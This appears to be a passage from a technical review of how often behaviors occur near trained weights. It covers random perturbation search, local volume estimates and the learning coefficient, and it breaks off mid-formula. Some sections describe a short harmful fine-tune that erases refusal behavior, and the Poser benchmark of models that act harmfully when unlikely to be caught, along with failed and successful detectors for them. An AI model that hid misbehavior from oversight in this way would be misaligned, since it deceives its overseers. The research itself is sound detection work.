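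D is 0 if the same copies rank highest on every task and 1 if the rankings are unrelated on average. D rose with model size, and Gan and Isola conclude that large models are surrounded by specialists, which improve at one task and get worse at others. A D near 1 is weak evidence for this conclusion. If improving at one task usually made a model worse at the others, the correlations would be negative and D would exceed 1 (the maximum for seven tasks is 7/6). Random error in the test scores would also produce unrelated rankings if the copies were nearly equal in quality. Some of the differences are certainly real, because copies chosen on 200 training examples also beat the original model on test questions, but that doesn't show that these copies got worse at other tasks.

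### A small model with three regimes

To find out what makes useful changes common, Gan and Isola trained a small network to continue one-dimensional curves by predicting each value from those before it. The training curves included sine waves, straight lines, sigmoids, and square and sawtooth waves. They then made 1,000 copies of the network, each randomly altered with σ = 0.002, and looked at how the copies continued a straight line from its start.

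When the network had trained on all the curve types, the altered copies produced many different continuations resembling those types, and some followed the line closely. Gan and Isola call this the thicket regime. Without pretraining, noise of this size had almost no effect on the continuations, and larger noise changed them without producing good ones. This is the needle-in-a-haystack regime, where only a directed search such as gradient descent can find a solution. When the network had trained only on straight lines, it was already nearly perfect, so noise could not improve it. They call this the plateau regime.

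A solution density near zero can therefore mean either that random noise can't produce the behavior or that the model already has it. Counting the behavior directly distinguishes the two cases. The experiment also suggests that random changes mostly bring out variations on what pretraining covered, although Gan and Isola do not claim to know whether variety in the data produces thickets in language models.

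### What a "task expert" does

Gan and Isola use the term "task expert" for an altered model that does better on a task. They also turned random search into a training method, RandOpt, which samples up to 5,000 weight changes, keeps the 50 models that score best on 200 training examples, and takes a majority vote of their answers. To see where the gains come from, they compared a vote of 50 altered copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with the original on 1,319 GSM8K questions.

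The vote scored 86.7%. Of this, 19.0 points came from questions where the original model had found the right number but had not written it in the required format, and 12.3 points came from questions it had answered wrongly. The vote lost 0.7 points on questions the original model had answered correctly. These figures imply that the original model scored about 56% under this strict check, but the main results give it 79.8%, presumably with more lenient grading. The apparent gain is thus about 31 points under the strict check and 7 under the main results' grading.

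A density on GSM8K includes both networks that reason better and networks that only put the answer in the right place. Gan and Isola acknowledge this and say that an expert, in their sense, only has to do well on the benchmark. Estimating how frequent a behavior is requires narrower tests, such as "writes the answer in the required format" and "gets the right number where the base model did not", with a separate count for each.

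A model's score can improve without the model getting better at the task, as happened on a chemistry task that involves sorting reactions into ten types. Dufour and colleagues used noise, selection and voting to bring Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to 24.9%, while voting over ordinary samples from the model reached at most 6.9%. But the selected models named the most common type for 76% of the reactions, and always naming that type would have scored 31.9%.

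Dufour and colleagues also tested whether the gains depend on changing the weights. They first added noise to only one component of OLMo-3-7B-Instruct's first layer block, which produced at least 85% of the gain from full-weight noise on Countdown. Then they froze every weight and added a random number to each token's logit, the score from which the model computes that token's probability. The random numbers stay the same for all inputs, so each draw gives a model with a fixed preference for some tokens over others. After the same selection and voting, accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, rose from 63.3% to 81.3%, while full-weight noise reached 74.7% with the same number of draws. With 5,000 draws each, the two methods were statistically indistinguishable on 22 of 28 combinations of model and task.

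These comparisons mostly concern votes of 50 models. Solution density concerns single altered models, so it could still be as high as Gan and Isola report. But RandOpt's success is now weaker evidence that many networks with different skills lie near the pretrained weights, since randomly favoring certain words works about as well. Dufour and colleagues say that useful structure near the pretrained weights may still exist. Their largest language model has seven billion weights, far fewer than the largest model in Gan and Isola's density measurements.

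### A search for nine chosen behaviors

Benchmarks mix many behaviors, so a search for behaviors chosen in advance is more informative. *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) searches for nine such behaviors in 18 language models. Four are traits: answering in French, as a pirate, as a grumpy critic or in bullet points. Three apply a rule to the input, such as copying it or returning its last word. The other two, a letter cipher and a lookup table, use arbitrary codes that a model can learn only from the fine-tuning data.

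For each model, the experiment drew 300 altered copies at each of several noise sizes, scored every copy on 32 items, and scored the best 20 again on 64 new items. A copy counts as an expert if it still writes fluently and beats the original model by at least 10 points on the new items.

The second test is needed because the best scores in a large sample are partly luck. Suppose all 300 copies have a true accuracy of 50% but get different questions right. Scores on 32 questions would have a standard deviation of 8.8 points, so the best copy would typically score about 75%, and all of the top 20 would appear to beat 50% by more than 10 points. On new questions, their average would fall back to 50%. However, if the second test has 64 questions and the original model gets half of them right, about one in twenty of these copies would still pass by luck.

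On GSM8K, the search found experts in 12 of the 18 models. The expert fraction, the share of the 20 rechecked copies that pass, averaged 0.20. It was 0.87 for two models, between 0.12 and 0.68 for six, and at most 0.03 for the other ten. Those ten include four of the 12 models with experts, and luck could explain the result in those four. The expert fraction differs from the solution density because it covers only copies that had already done well. A fraction of 0.87 corresponds to about 17 passes in 300 draws, or 6%, which is a minimum because the other 280 copies had no second test.

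Gröger and colleagues scaled the noise for each model by how far it moved the hidden states (the activations that pass from layer to layer). With this adjustment, the expert fraction did not consistently rise with model size. It was 0.12 for a model with 27 billion weights and 0.87 for Qwen2.5-3B. This is a reason not to rely on a trend measured at one noise scale, but it doesn't refute Gan and Isola's trend, since the models come from different families and start from different scores.

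Experts for the nine chosen behaviors were rare, appearing in 12 of the 162 combinations of model and behavior. The average expert fraction was 0.013. All 12 combinations involved copying, a conditional form of copying, or bullet points. No model had experts for French, pirate or grumpy critic.

### The constant shift and the width of its region

Gröger and colleagues explain these results with a simple "shift adapter", which learns one vector per layer and adds it to the hidden state at every position of every input. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, it has about 40,000 trainable parameters, compared with 9.2 million for a rank-8 LoRA. Averaged over 17 tasks and 18 models, accuracy was 0.746 with the shift adapter, 0.745 with the LoRA and 0.620 without adaptation.

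The trained LoRAs also act largely like a constant shift. When Gröger and colleagues replaced each LoRA's output with its average over inputs, the LoRAs kept 85% of their gain on the tasks. When they subtracted that average instead, 61% of the gain remained, so the part that varies between inputs could also produce much of it. In-context learning, which relies on examples in the prompt, appears to work differently, since its average shift is nearly at right angles to LoRA's.

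A LoRA with random weights also shifts different task inputs in similar directions. These shifts had an average cosine of 0.84 with their mean (a cosine of 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle), but the cosine between that mean and the trained shift was only 0.06. Low-rank noise thus seems to produce a consistent shift across inputs, as training does, but in directions unrelated to the trained one.

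To measure how precise a shift must be, Gröger and colleagues scaled trained shifts by various factors and rotated them by various angles, then checked how much of the behavior remained. At the median, a shift kept at least half of its gain when scaled to between 0.61 and 1.86 times its trained length, and when rotated by up to 50 degrees. For the traits, the gain halved after a rotation of 44 degrees toward a random direction, but after only 26 degrees toward another trait's shift. They define the size of a behavior's region as the share of a grid of lengths and angles where at least half of the gain survives.

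In this account, random noise produces an expert when it lands in the behavior's region, which happens more often when the region is wider. The data partly fit this. When the model-behavior combinations are split into quarters by region width, experts turned up for none in the narrowest quarter and for 3%, 10% and 17% in the successively wider ones. But the trained behavior was also stronger where regions were wider, so width may partly reflect how easily a model takes up a behavior by any method.

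A calculation that is not in their paper shows that the width of a single region can't explain the hits. In d dimensions, the chance that a random direction falls within an angle a of a given one is of order (sin a)^(d−1), for angles below 90 degrees. Hidden states in models of about eight billion weights often have 4,096 dimensions. With a = 50°, the chance is

$$(\sin 50^\circ)^{4095} \approx 10^{-474}.$$

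A random direction in that space typically has a cosine of about 1/64 with the trained shift. An angle of 50 degrees requires a cosine of 0.64, so no feasible number of random draws would produce a direction that close to the trained shift.

Gröger and colleagues do not consider the number of dimensions in their account of their search. They say that experts and trained adapters reach the same state, but the evidence they report supports a weaker claim. The changes that GSM8K experts make to the hidden states have a median cosine of 0.23 with those of the trained adapter, an angle of about 77 degrees. That is much closer than chance, but far outside the 50-degree limit they measured for the nine behaviors. A longer push can partly make up for a wide angle, because the size of the shift along the trained direction mattered most in their measurements. At a cosine of 0.23, the push would have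 to be about three times the trained length to keep 70% of that component. In a typical random direction, it would have to be about 45 times the trained length, which would probably break the model.

Random search can succeed only if many different directions produce the behavior, or if the network turns random weight noise into a limited set of changes to the hidden states. A shift adapter trained on an expert's answers kept only 48% of the expert's improvement, compared with 92% when it was trained on the trained adapter's own answers. Much of what an expert does may therefore not be the trained shift.

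The lookup table is a further reason to doubt that a wide region is enough for a behavior to have experts. Its region is wider by angle than that of bullet points (52 degrees against 47), yet it had no experts, while bullet points had them in four models. A model can write bullet points in many ways and has seen them often, but random noise would have to contain the table by accident.

Gröger and colleagues also tried to predict in advance whether a shift adapter would work. They invented six rules that sort lists of made-up words into three classes, and fitted a linear formula that predicts the class from the unaltered model's hidden states. Over 24 combinations of rule and model, the formula's accuracy had a correlation of 0.98 with the trained shift adapter's accuracy. On a rule that depended on the number of vowels, both accuracies stayed near chance (33%), but a rank-64 LoRA reached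 52% and 55% in the two models they report. The formula therefore gives a good idea of what a constant shift can bring out, but LoRA can go beyond that. Neither result measures how frequent a behavior is.

### Why a few dimensions can be enough

Research on low-dimensional fine-tuning suggests why many directions might help. In random-subspace training, an experimenter draws a random matrix P with k columns, holds it fixed, and sets the weights to θ0 + Pz, so training can adjust only the k numbers in z. Gan and Isola report that Aghajanyan, Gupta and Zettlemoyer used this kind of restriction and found that fine-tuning often succeeds in a surprisingly small subspace.

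The dimension of the subspace hints at the dimension of the solution set. A random line through a room will almost surely miss a given wire but may well hit a given wall, because the wall has more dimensions. Roughly, a random k-dimensional subspace of a D-dimensional weight space meets a set of solutions only if the set has at least D − k dimensions. So if training succeeds with small k, the solution set must have nearly D dimensions, which means the weights can vary in nearly all independent directions and still be solutions.

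In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) took this much further. They used reinforcement learning to train an adapter with 13 adjustable numbers (26 bytes), and a Qwen2.5 model with about eight billion weights reached 91% on GSM8K. If only 13 dimensions mattered and the noise in them were strong enough, a random direction would fall within 50 degrees of a given one about once in 150 draws, so 300 draws would produce two such directions on average. This case is idealized because noise added to all the weights has the same small scale σ in those 13 directions as in every other. Such noise can succeed only if the required change is also small.

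The number of dimensions needed also depends on the training method. Morris and colleagues report that supervised fine-tuning needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to reach the same performance. The adapter presumably brought out an ability the model largely had already, as in the format repairs on GSM8K. A behavior that requires new information, like the lookup table, could need many more dimensions.

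### Noise tolerance and what fine-tuning does

Chen and colleagues examined the same neighborhoods to see how much noise a model can take before it loses an ability. In large models, benchmark scores stayed the same up to a certain noise level and then collapsed. They call the stable area a basin. It widens with model size and over the course of pretraining, and later training adds narrower basins for abilities such as mathematics, coding and refusing harmful requests. (The study is also listed at the ICLR 2026 conference, under the title *Exploring the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*.)

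A flat basin does not rule out a neighborhood full of improvements, because Chen and colleagues plotted each landscape along a single random direction, which cannot show improvements that only some directions bring. They also found that the model's written reasoning often changed inside the basin while the final answer stayed correct, so behavior can change even when the score does not.

One of their tests comes close to measuring the frequency of a disposition. They added random noise to the weights of Qwen2.5-7B and gave the noisy copies the harmful requests from the AdvBench benchmark. At a noise scale of σ = 0.01, they found with 99% confidence that more than 90% of random directions left the safety score unchanged. By this measure, the model's refusal behavior has a weight-space frequency above 90%.

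That figure would be a poor guide to fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on harmful data for ten steps, then moved its weights along the resulting direction. Safety collapsed quickly, while scores for mathematics, coding and general knowledge held up. Moving the weights toward the developers' long-context version of the model, by contrast, had much the same effect as random noise. A behavior can survive nearly all random changes and still disappear after a short fine-tune, because gradient descent moves the weights along the few directions that matter for the fine-tuning data.

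They also derive a guarantee that connects the two kinds of change. Let p be the average safety score under noise of scale σ, and let fine-tuning move the weights by a distance L. The average score of the fine-tuned model, under the same noise, is then at least

$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - L/\sigma\big),$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With their values p = 0.9 and σ = 0.003, the guaranteed score falls to 50% once L reaches 0.0038. But a random noise vector of that scale over seven billion weights has a length of about 250. Robustness to a long random step thus guarantees very little about a short step that training chooses, and Chen and colleagues themselves call the guarantee loose.

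### What random draws can't reach

With N draws, plain sampling can't detect behaviors much rarer than one in N. If none of 5,000 altered models shows a behavior, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.06% on its frequency. Methods that estimate volume indirectly can measure far smaller regions of weight space.

The limit is tighter for the conditional frequency, which counts only altered models that fit the fine-tuning data. If one draw in 1,000 fits, 5,000 draws give about five models to check for the behavior. If the data is hard to fit, none of the draws may fit it, even if the behavior is common among models that do. Random search therefore works best when a small change to the model is enough to fit the data.

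Most published results also concern benchmark scores. The nine behaviors studied by Gröger and colleagues and the refusal test used by Chen and colleagues are closer to dispositions. Three of the four traits are among the behaviors that random search never found. For a given model and noise size, 300 draws without a hit put the frequency below about 1%, provided that the first test on 32 items would have caught a model that had the trait. A tighter bound requires a test that can score thousands of altered models automatically, which is easy for the numerical answer to a word problem and much harder for a tendency to deceive.

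## Estimating the volume of weights that share a behavior

When a behavior is too rare to find by drawing random weights, an experimenter can start from a network that already has it and measure how far the weights can move before the behavior changes. Those distances can be used to estimate the volume of weights that share the behavior, much as someone at the center of a round room can calculate its floor area from the distance to the wall. Dividing the floor area by the area of the country gives the chance that a random point in the country falls inside the room, even when that chance is too small to measure by picking points.

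Scherlis and Belrose developed an algorithm of this kind by adapting an estimator that Huang, Emam and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Understanding generalization through visualization*.

### From distances to a probability

The local volume around a network, called the anchor, is the probability that weights drawn from a reference distribution land in a region around the anchor's weights θ where networks behave the same as the anchor. A network counts as behaving the same if the KL divergence between its outputs and the anchor's, averaged over a set of test inputs, is below a threshold ε, usually 0.01 nats. The region must also be a star domain, which means that this average divergence stays below ε along the straight line from θ to any point in the region.

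Scherlis and Belrose mainly measure volume using the zero-centered Gaussian distribution from which a network's initial weights are drawn, because ordinary volume would often be infinite. For example, some pixels are never used in their test images of handwritten digits, so the weights attached to those pixels can take any value without changing the network's outputs.

For a network with N weights, the algorithm has four steps:

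1. Draw a random direction u in weight space.
2. Move the weights from the anchor along u, and use binary search to find the distance r(u) at which the average KL divergence reaches ε.
3. Integrate the reference density ρ along this line from the anchor to the edge, giving distance t a weight of t^(N−1), because a sphere of radius t in N dimensions has a surface proportional to t^(N−1).
4. Repeat for many directions, average the results, and multiply by the surface area of the unit sphere, |S^(N−1)|.

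In one formula, the local volume is

$$V = |S^{N-1}|\;\mathrm{E}_u\!\left[\int_0^{r(u)} \rho(\theta + t u)\,t^{N-1}\,dt\right].$$

The method requires no training beyond the anchor's own, only repeated passes over the test inputs.

### Why a few long directions decide the result

If the density ρ is roughly constant, each direction u contributes in proportion to r(u)^N. When N is in the millions, directions with a slightly larger r(u) than the rest dominate the average, and a random sample will almost certainly miss the directions where r(u) is largest.

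Suppose the region is an ellipsoid in a million dimensions, with a radius of 1 along half of its axes and 10 along the other half. Its volume equals that of a ball whose radius is the geometric mean of these, 3.16. But a random direction has a component along every axis, and the short axes limit the distance from the center to the boundary, which is almost always about 1.41. This is too small by a factor of 2.25, and over a million dimensions that makes the estimated volume too small by about 350,000 orders of magnitude. Rare directions that lie almost entirely along the long axes would bring the average up to the correct value, but no feasible sample contains any.

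Scherlis and Belrose show that the estimate is nearly always too low. By Markov's inequality, the chance of overestimating the volume by m orders of magnitude is at most one in 10^m. Their samples vary over thousands or millions of orders of magnitude, so even an overestimate of 100 orders, which is extremely unlikely, would be negligible. The result is therefore a lower bound unless every direction gives the same estimate. Sampling more directions helps very little, because the final figure is close to the largest single sample.

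To reduce the error, they use importance sampling, drawing flat directions more often and then correcting for it. They multiply each random direction u by a matrix P with determinant 1 to get v = Pu, measure the distance along v, and divide the result by |v|^N. If the region is an ellipsoid and P matches its shape, every direction gives the exact volume.

For large networks, Scherlis and Belrose take P from the statistics of Adam, a popular optimizer that keeps a running average of each weight's squared gradient. A small average suggests that the weight can move a long way before the outputs change much. Any choice of P gives a lower bound, so the choice with the largest estimate is the most accurate. In a network of 4,810 weights, Adam's averages worked much better than no adjustment, but surprisingly, the full matrix of second derivatives did not. Scherlis and Belrose worry that an elaborate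 P could suit one anchor better than another, so they always report the unadjusted estimate too.

### What the estimates show

For Pythia 31M, which has about 31 million weights, they estimate that the probability of drawing a network within 0.01 nats of the trained model is

$$\frac{1}{10^{3.6\times 10^8}},$$

or one in 1 followed by 360 million zeros. They say it is unclear how close their estimates are to the true values.

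A rough check suggests that this estimate is far too low. It corresponds to about 39 bits of information per weight. Rounding every weight to an ordinary 32-bit number barely changes a network's outputs, and specifying a weight of typical size to that precision takes only about 26 bits relative to the Gaussian. The set of networks that round to the same numbers should lie well within the region, so the true probability is probably much larger, unless training pushed many weights far into the Gaussian's tails.

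Comparisons over time are more informative if the error stays about the same. The estimated volume of Pythia 31M fell sharply early in training and then declined smoothly and roughly exponentially. Estimates that used Adam's statistics were modestly larger than those that didn't, but the two curves were parallel.

Scherlis and Belrose also compared a normal image classifier with 3.4 million weights to a "poisoned" one, which they trained to fit the same data while doing badly on a held-out set. By the end of training, the poisoned network had the smaller volume, even when they measured outputs only on the ordinary training images, where the two networks behaved alike. For much of training, however, the poisoned network had the larger volume. This changed at around 30,000 steps, when its losses on the validation and poison sets diverged. The result of comparing two networks' volumes can therefore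 depend on when in training the comparison is made.

Huang and colleagues had found a similar difference on photographs of house numbers, where bad solutions had volumes more than 10,000 orders of magnitude smaller than good ones. In a network with a million weights, a difference of 10,000 orders of magnitude in volume corresponds to an average difference of only 2.3% in radius.

### The accuracy that a comparison needs

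Increasing the radius by 1% in each of a million dimensions multiplies the volume by 1.01^1,000,000, which adds about 10,000 nats to its logarithm. Comparing two behaviors requires knowing the difference between their log-volumes to within about one nat, because a behavior three times as common as another has a log-volume only 1.1 nats larger. The radius must therefore be estimated more accurately when more weights can vary.

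| Weights that can vary | Effect of a 1% error in radius | Radius error that adds one nat |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 0.13 nats | 8% |
| 40,000 | 400 nats | 0.0025% |
| 1 million | 10,000 nats | 0.0001% |
| 9.2 million | 92,000 nats | 0.00001% |
| 31 million | 310,000 nats | 0.000003% |

The current estimator can reliably detect a difference in log volume between two behaviors only when it is enormous. If the difference were 10,000 nats, the rarer behavior would practically never occur among random draws. But in Yang and Park's experiment, 22% of the pretrained models generalized after fine-tuning, which is log odds of −1.3 nats. If weight-space frequencies are often this moderate, the estimator can't tell which of two behaviors is more common.

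Some of the error may cancel when both anchors come from the same pretrained model, since their regions could have similar shapes and the experimenter can use the same random directions for both. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) report that the ranking of solutions by volume was stable on image tasks, where 50 directions gave the same trends as 500. The ranking was less stable when they classified points on a "swiss roll" spiral. The choice of loss threshold could change which solution looked larger on that task, and random seeds changed the volume about as much as the amount of training data did.

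Scherlis and Belrose suggest thermodynamic integration, a slower method that could be used to check their estimates. It samples networks under gradually stricter limits on the cost and combines the results into a volume, so it doesn't rely on rare long directions. Another option is to let fewer weights vary. The first row of the table corresponds to the 13-parameter adapter that Morris and colleagues trained, for which a 1% error would hardly matter. The second and fourth rows correspond to the shift adapter and the rank-8 LoRA that Gröger and colleagues compared. This would give a frequency among adapters of that kind, which may differ from the frequency among all changes to the weights.

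### From one network to a behavior after fine-tuning

The published estimates concern the chance of drawing a particular trained network from scratch. A prior over fine-tuned behaviors requires a different reference distribution, centered on the pretrained weights θ0. The anchor would be a fine-tuned network that shows the behavior, at some distance L from θ0. If the reference distribution is Gaussian noise of scale σ, its density at the anchor is lower than at θ0 by a factor of

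$$e^{-L^2/(2\sigma^2)}.$$

At σ = 0.005, the scale at which Gan and Isola measured solution density, a distance of 1 from θ0 lowers the log-density by 20,000 nats. Doubling σ reduces this to 5,000. If the region is much narrower than σ in the direction of θ0, its log-probability falls by about the same amount. A comparison between behaviors that need different-sized changes to the weights can therefore depend heavily on σ. Centering the distribution on the anchor, an alternative EleutherAI mentions, would hide this dependence because it ignores how far training had to move the weights.

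The test for the edge of the region must change too. A KL threshold of 0.01 nats accepts only networks nearly identical to the anchor, but two networks can both refuse harmful requests in quite different words. The experimenter should instead follow each direction until the network stops showing the behavior on the stated inputs. For the conditional frequency, she would also stop where the network no longer fits the fine-tuning data. Scherlis and Belrose considered a looser region of this type, containing every nearby network with a low loss. They preferred KL because it gives more compact regions that fit the star shape better. With a behavioral test, the line might leave the region and enter it again farther out, and the algorithm would miss any part of the region beyond the first exit.

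Even a perfect measurement around one anchor would not give the behavior's total frequency, because networks with the same behavior can form many separate regions. Some of these regions are copies that differ only in the order of their hidden units. A layer of 1,000 units has 1000! orderings, which add about 5,900 nats to the log of the total if the reference distribution is centered on zero. A derivation in *The Role of Symmetry in Optimizing Overparameterized Networks* (2026) accounts for such copies by assuming that their regions don't overlap. Around a pretrained model, most reordered copies are too far from θ0 to matter, but many nearby regions may still produce the behavior in different ways.

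Fan and colleagues stress that many small regions can together have more volume than a large one. An experimenter could fine-tune repeatedly and measure the region around each result, but she would have to avoid counting overlapping regions twice, and she would miss any regions that training never reached. So a behavior's total volume could be large even if every region she measured was small.

*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) estimates volumes without an anchor, though only in binary networks. It uses the Wang–Landau algorithm, a random walk that becomes less likely to revisit accuracy levels it has often visited. The walk therefore reaches rare levels too, and the adjustments needed to keep the visits even show how common each level is. The estimates cover combinations of training and test accuracy across all regions at once, which bears on whether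 training finds solutions in proportion to their volume. Applying this method to a pretrained language model would require a very long walk, with a behavioral test at each step.

Scherlis and Belrose also propose measuring the region of initial weights from which training leads to a given behavior. They say the probability of this region would almost exactly match the chance that training produces the behavior. For LoRA fine-tuning with a fixed data order, the equivalent region would be the set of starting values of A that lead to the behavior. Measuring it would estimate a run frequency rather than a weight-space frequency. Without a shortcut, though, testing each point would take a complete fine-tuning run.

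### EleutherAI's follow-up tests

EleutherAI, where Scherlis and Belrose work, tested whether local volume is useful for other purposes. In one project, researchers there tested whether it reflects what a network tends to learn. Earlier work on random networks had suggested that larger weights and more layers lead to more complex functions, which should have smaller volumes. EleutherAI did not find this pattern when it measured volumes for networks with one to five added layers, five activation functions and a range of weight scales, using 100 seeds for each setting.

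EleutherAI then trained the networks on modular addition, in which sums wrap around as on a clock. Volumes generally fell during training, as they had for Pythia, but they did not predict which networks would learn well. Networks with the ReLU activation function had similar volumes to those with GELU, but more of the GELU networks "grokked", meaning they began to generalize long after fitting the training data. EleutherAI concluded that a single measure of complexity is unlikely to capture a network's inductive bias.

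Another test, *Poser* (Clymer, Juang and Field, 2024), used 36 copies of LLaMA-13B fine-tuned to choose actions in role-play scenarios. Half always chose harmless actions, while the others chose harmful ones when they were unlikely to be caught. The benchmark pairs each harmless model with each misaligned one, and a detector must identify the misaligned model using only prompts on which both give the same answer. One detector added noise to the activations in a middle layer and checked which model shifted more toward harmful answers. It identified the right model in 98% of the 324 pairs.

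EleutherAI expected weight noise to work similarly, since a model that is reasoning strategically might be easier to disturb. It measured local volume for some of the benchmark's models, both when changing all layers and when changing only layer 15. On average, the misaligned models' behavior changed slightly less than the aligned models', the opposite of the prediction, and volume distinguished the two groups poorly whether EleutherAI treated high or low volume as the sign of misalignment. In its replication, activation noise did separate the groups, but only when the noise was strong. Local volume depends on how far the weights can move before the outputs change by a small amount, which may be why it didn't reflect a difference that appeared only under strong noise.

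EleutherAI also used local volume to detect anomalies, meaning inputs that a model processes in an unusual way. It computed a separate volume for each input and flagged the inputs with small volumes. It measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a method ranks a random anomalous input above a random normal one, so guessing scores 0.5. The volume method averaged 0.380 over eight datasets, worse than guessing. Comparing each input's distances along a fixed set of directions with those of trusted inputs scored 0.572 over ten datasets. Two methods based on the model's activations scored 0.741 and 0.762.

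After these results, EleutherAI said it had no plans to continue the research. It argued that people can interpret training data but not individual weights, and began studying how a model's behavior depends on its data. The failures are strong evidence against using local volume to detect misalignment or anomalies. They are weaker evidence against using volume to estimate frequencies, because EleutherAI measured regions of near-identical networks around individual models and did not compare the total volumes of aligned and misaligned behavior around LLaMA-13B. The modular-addition result is the most relevant to frequencies, since it shows networks with similar volumes learning differently.

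### The rescaling objection

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, raised a more basic objection to measuring volume in weight space. In a network with ReLU activations, one can multiply all the weights in one layer by a positive number α and divide those in the next layer by α without changing the function. If the layers have n₁ and n₂ weights, this multiplies the volume of any region by

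$$\alpha^{\,n_1-n_2}.$$

If the first layer has 1,000 more weights than the second, doubling the first layer's weights and halving the second's multiplies the volume by 2^1000, or about 10^301. Two networks that compute the same function can therefore have very different volumes. Dinh and colleagues also prove that in a ReLU network with one hidden layer, the full connected region of low loss around a solution has infinite volume because the rescaling can continue indefinitely, so all solutions are equally large by that measure.

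Fan and colleagues reply that the volume of a star domain may be less sensitive to rescaling than other measures. They calculate it exactly for a model with two weights, f(x) = w₂w₁x, and find that rescaling leaves it unchanged, but they say it is unclear whether this holds in higher dimensions. For ordinary volume, the formula from Dinh and colleagues shows that it holds only when the two layers have the same number of weights. Rescaling turns straight lines into straight lines, so it turns one star domain into another and multiplies its volume by α^(n₁−n₂), where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of weights in the two layers. In the two-weight model, n₁ and n₂ are both 1, so this factor is 1.

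The rest of their defense is more practical. They compensate for rescaling with filter normalization, which scales the random changes to the size of the weights in each layer or filter. Without it, the results on handwritten digits varied more but showed the same trends. They also argue that differences between solutions are often much larger than the errors. Finally, they argue that a local volume may be more useful than the true one, because networks far apart in the same low-loss region can generalize very differently.

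A fixed reference distribution answers part of the objection. The total probability of a behavior includes every rescaled copy of every network that shows it, so it doesn't depend on which copy the experimenter finds. It still depends on how the pretrained weights are scaled. Suppose two base models compute the same function, but one has the weights of one layer doubled and those of the next halved. Gaussian noise with the same σ disturbs the two models differently, so a behavior can have a different weight-space frequency in each. Filter normalization removes this difference by scaling the noise along with the weights.

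## The local learning coefficient and free energy

Rescaling two layers multiplies the volume of every region by the same factor, so it doesn't change how quickly the volume shrinks as the loss threshold is lowered. The local learning coefficient (LLC) measures this rate of shrinking. Lau, Furman and colleagues introduced it in *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) and proved that it stays the same under any smooth, reversible change of coordinates in weight space. It comes from singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which many different weights give the same function.

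### The volume law

Let θ* be a local minimum of the loss, averaged over all the data the model could meet, and let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weights whose loss is within ε of this minimum. As ε approaches zero,

$$V(\varepsilon) \approx c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}\,(-\log \varepsilon)^{m-1}.$$

The exponent λ is the LLC, c is a positive constant, and m is a positive whole number called the multiplicity. For a network with a single weight w and loss w², the loss is below ε when w lies between −√ε and √ε. This interval has length 2ε^(1/2), so λ = 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, the length is 2ε^(1/4) and λ = 1/4. Making ε 10,000 times smaller shrinks the first interval by a factor of 100 and the second by a factor of 10. A lower LLC therefore means that the set of nearby weights with loss below ε shrinks more slowly as ε decreases.

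| Loss | V(ε) | λ | m |
|---|---|---|---|
| w² | 2ε^(1/2) | 1/2 | 1 |
| w⁴ | 2ε^(1/4) | 1/4 | 1 |
| w₁² + w₂² | πε | 1 | 1 |
| w₁², with w₂ free between −1 and 1 | 4ε^(1/2) | 1/2 | 1 |
| w₁²w₂², with both between −1 and 1 | 4ε^(1/2)(1 + ½ log(1/ε)) | 1/2 | 2 |

If the loss curves upward like a bowl in all N directions, the LLC, λ, is N/2 at every minimum and cannot be used to distinguish solutions. Neural networks have many directions in which the loss is flat or nearly flat, which lower λ below N/2, and different solutions can have different values. λ is also the number of extra bits needed to specify the weights when the allowed excess loss is halved.

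### Which solution a Bayesian learner prefers

A Bayesian learner starts with a prior density φ over weights and multiplies it by the probability that each setting of the weights gives to the n training examples. That probability is exp(−nL_n(θ)), where L_n is the average training loss. The free energy of a region R is the negative logarithm of the total:

$$F(R) = -\log \int_R e^{-nL_n(\theta)}\,\varphi(\theta)\,d\theta.$$

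After seeing the data, the learner's odds on region A against region B are e^(F(B) − F(A)), so it prefers the region with the lower free energy. Watanabe's formula gives the two largest terms for a region around a solution θ*:

$$F \approx n L_n(\theta^*) + \lambda \log n.$$

The second term follows roughly from the volume law. Weights whose loss is more than about 1/n above the minimum keep little of their probability, so the effective volume that remains is V(1/n). When m = 1, this volume is c·n^(−λ), and its negative logarithm is λ log n − log c.

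Suppose solution A has an LLC lower by 2, while solution B has a loss lower by 0.00001 per example. Then

$$F_A - F_B = 0.00001\,n - 2\log n.$$

| Examples | Cost of A's higher loss | Saving from A's lower LLC | F_A − F_B | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 10 nats | 27.6 nats | −17.6 | 45 million to 1 for A |
| 10 million | 100 nats | 32.2 nats | 67.8 | 3 × 10²⁹ to 1 for B |

The preference switches at about 3 million examples. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau et al., 2025) describes the general pattern, in which a simpler solution can be preferred while data is scarce, but the term that grows with n eventually favors the solution with the lower loss. The paper notes that a mature theory explains these switches for Bayesian learners, but the evidence for gradient descent is only empirical.

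With an ambiguous training set, both solutions can have the same loss. If everything else is equal, the solution whose LLC is lower by 2 is favored by n² to 1, or a million to one after 1,000 examples. Moderate odds require nearly equal LLCs. For a Bayesian learner to match the 22% in Yang and Park's experiment after 1,000 examples, the two LLCs would have to differ by less than 0.2. The formula holds only for large n, and a fine-tuning set of 1,000 examples may be too small for a model with billions of weights.

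### Estimating the LLC by sampling

Lau and colleagues estimate the LLC by letting the weights wander around a solution and measuring how much the loss rises. Their method has four steps:

1. Train the network to a solution θ* and record its loss L_n(θ*).
2. From θ*, take many small steps. Each step combines a move that lowers the loss on a random batch, a pull back toward θ*, and random noise.
3. Discard the early steps, then average the loss over the remaining ones.
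4. Subtract L_n(θ*) from this average and multiply by nβ.

The sampling procedure is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). With step size η, each step is

$$\Delta\theta = \frac{\eta}{2}\big[-n\beta\,\nabla L_{\text{batch}}(\theta) - \gamma(\theta - \theta^*)\big] + N(0, \eta),$$

and the estimate is

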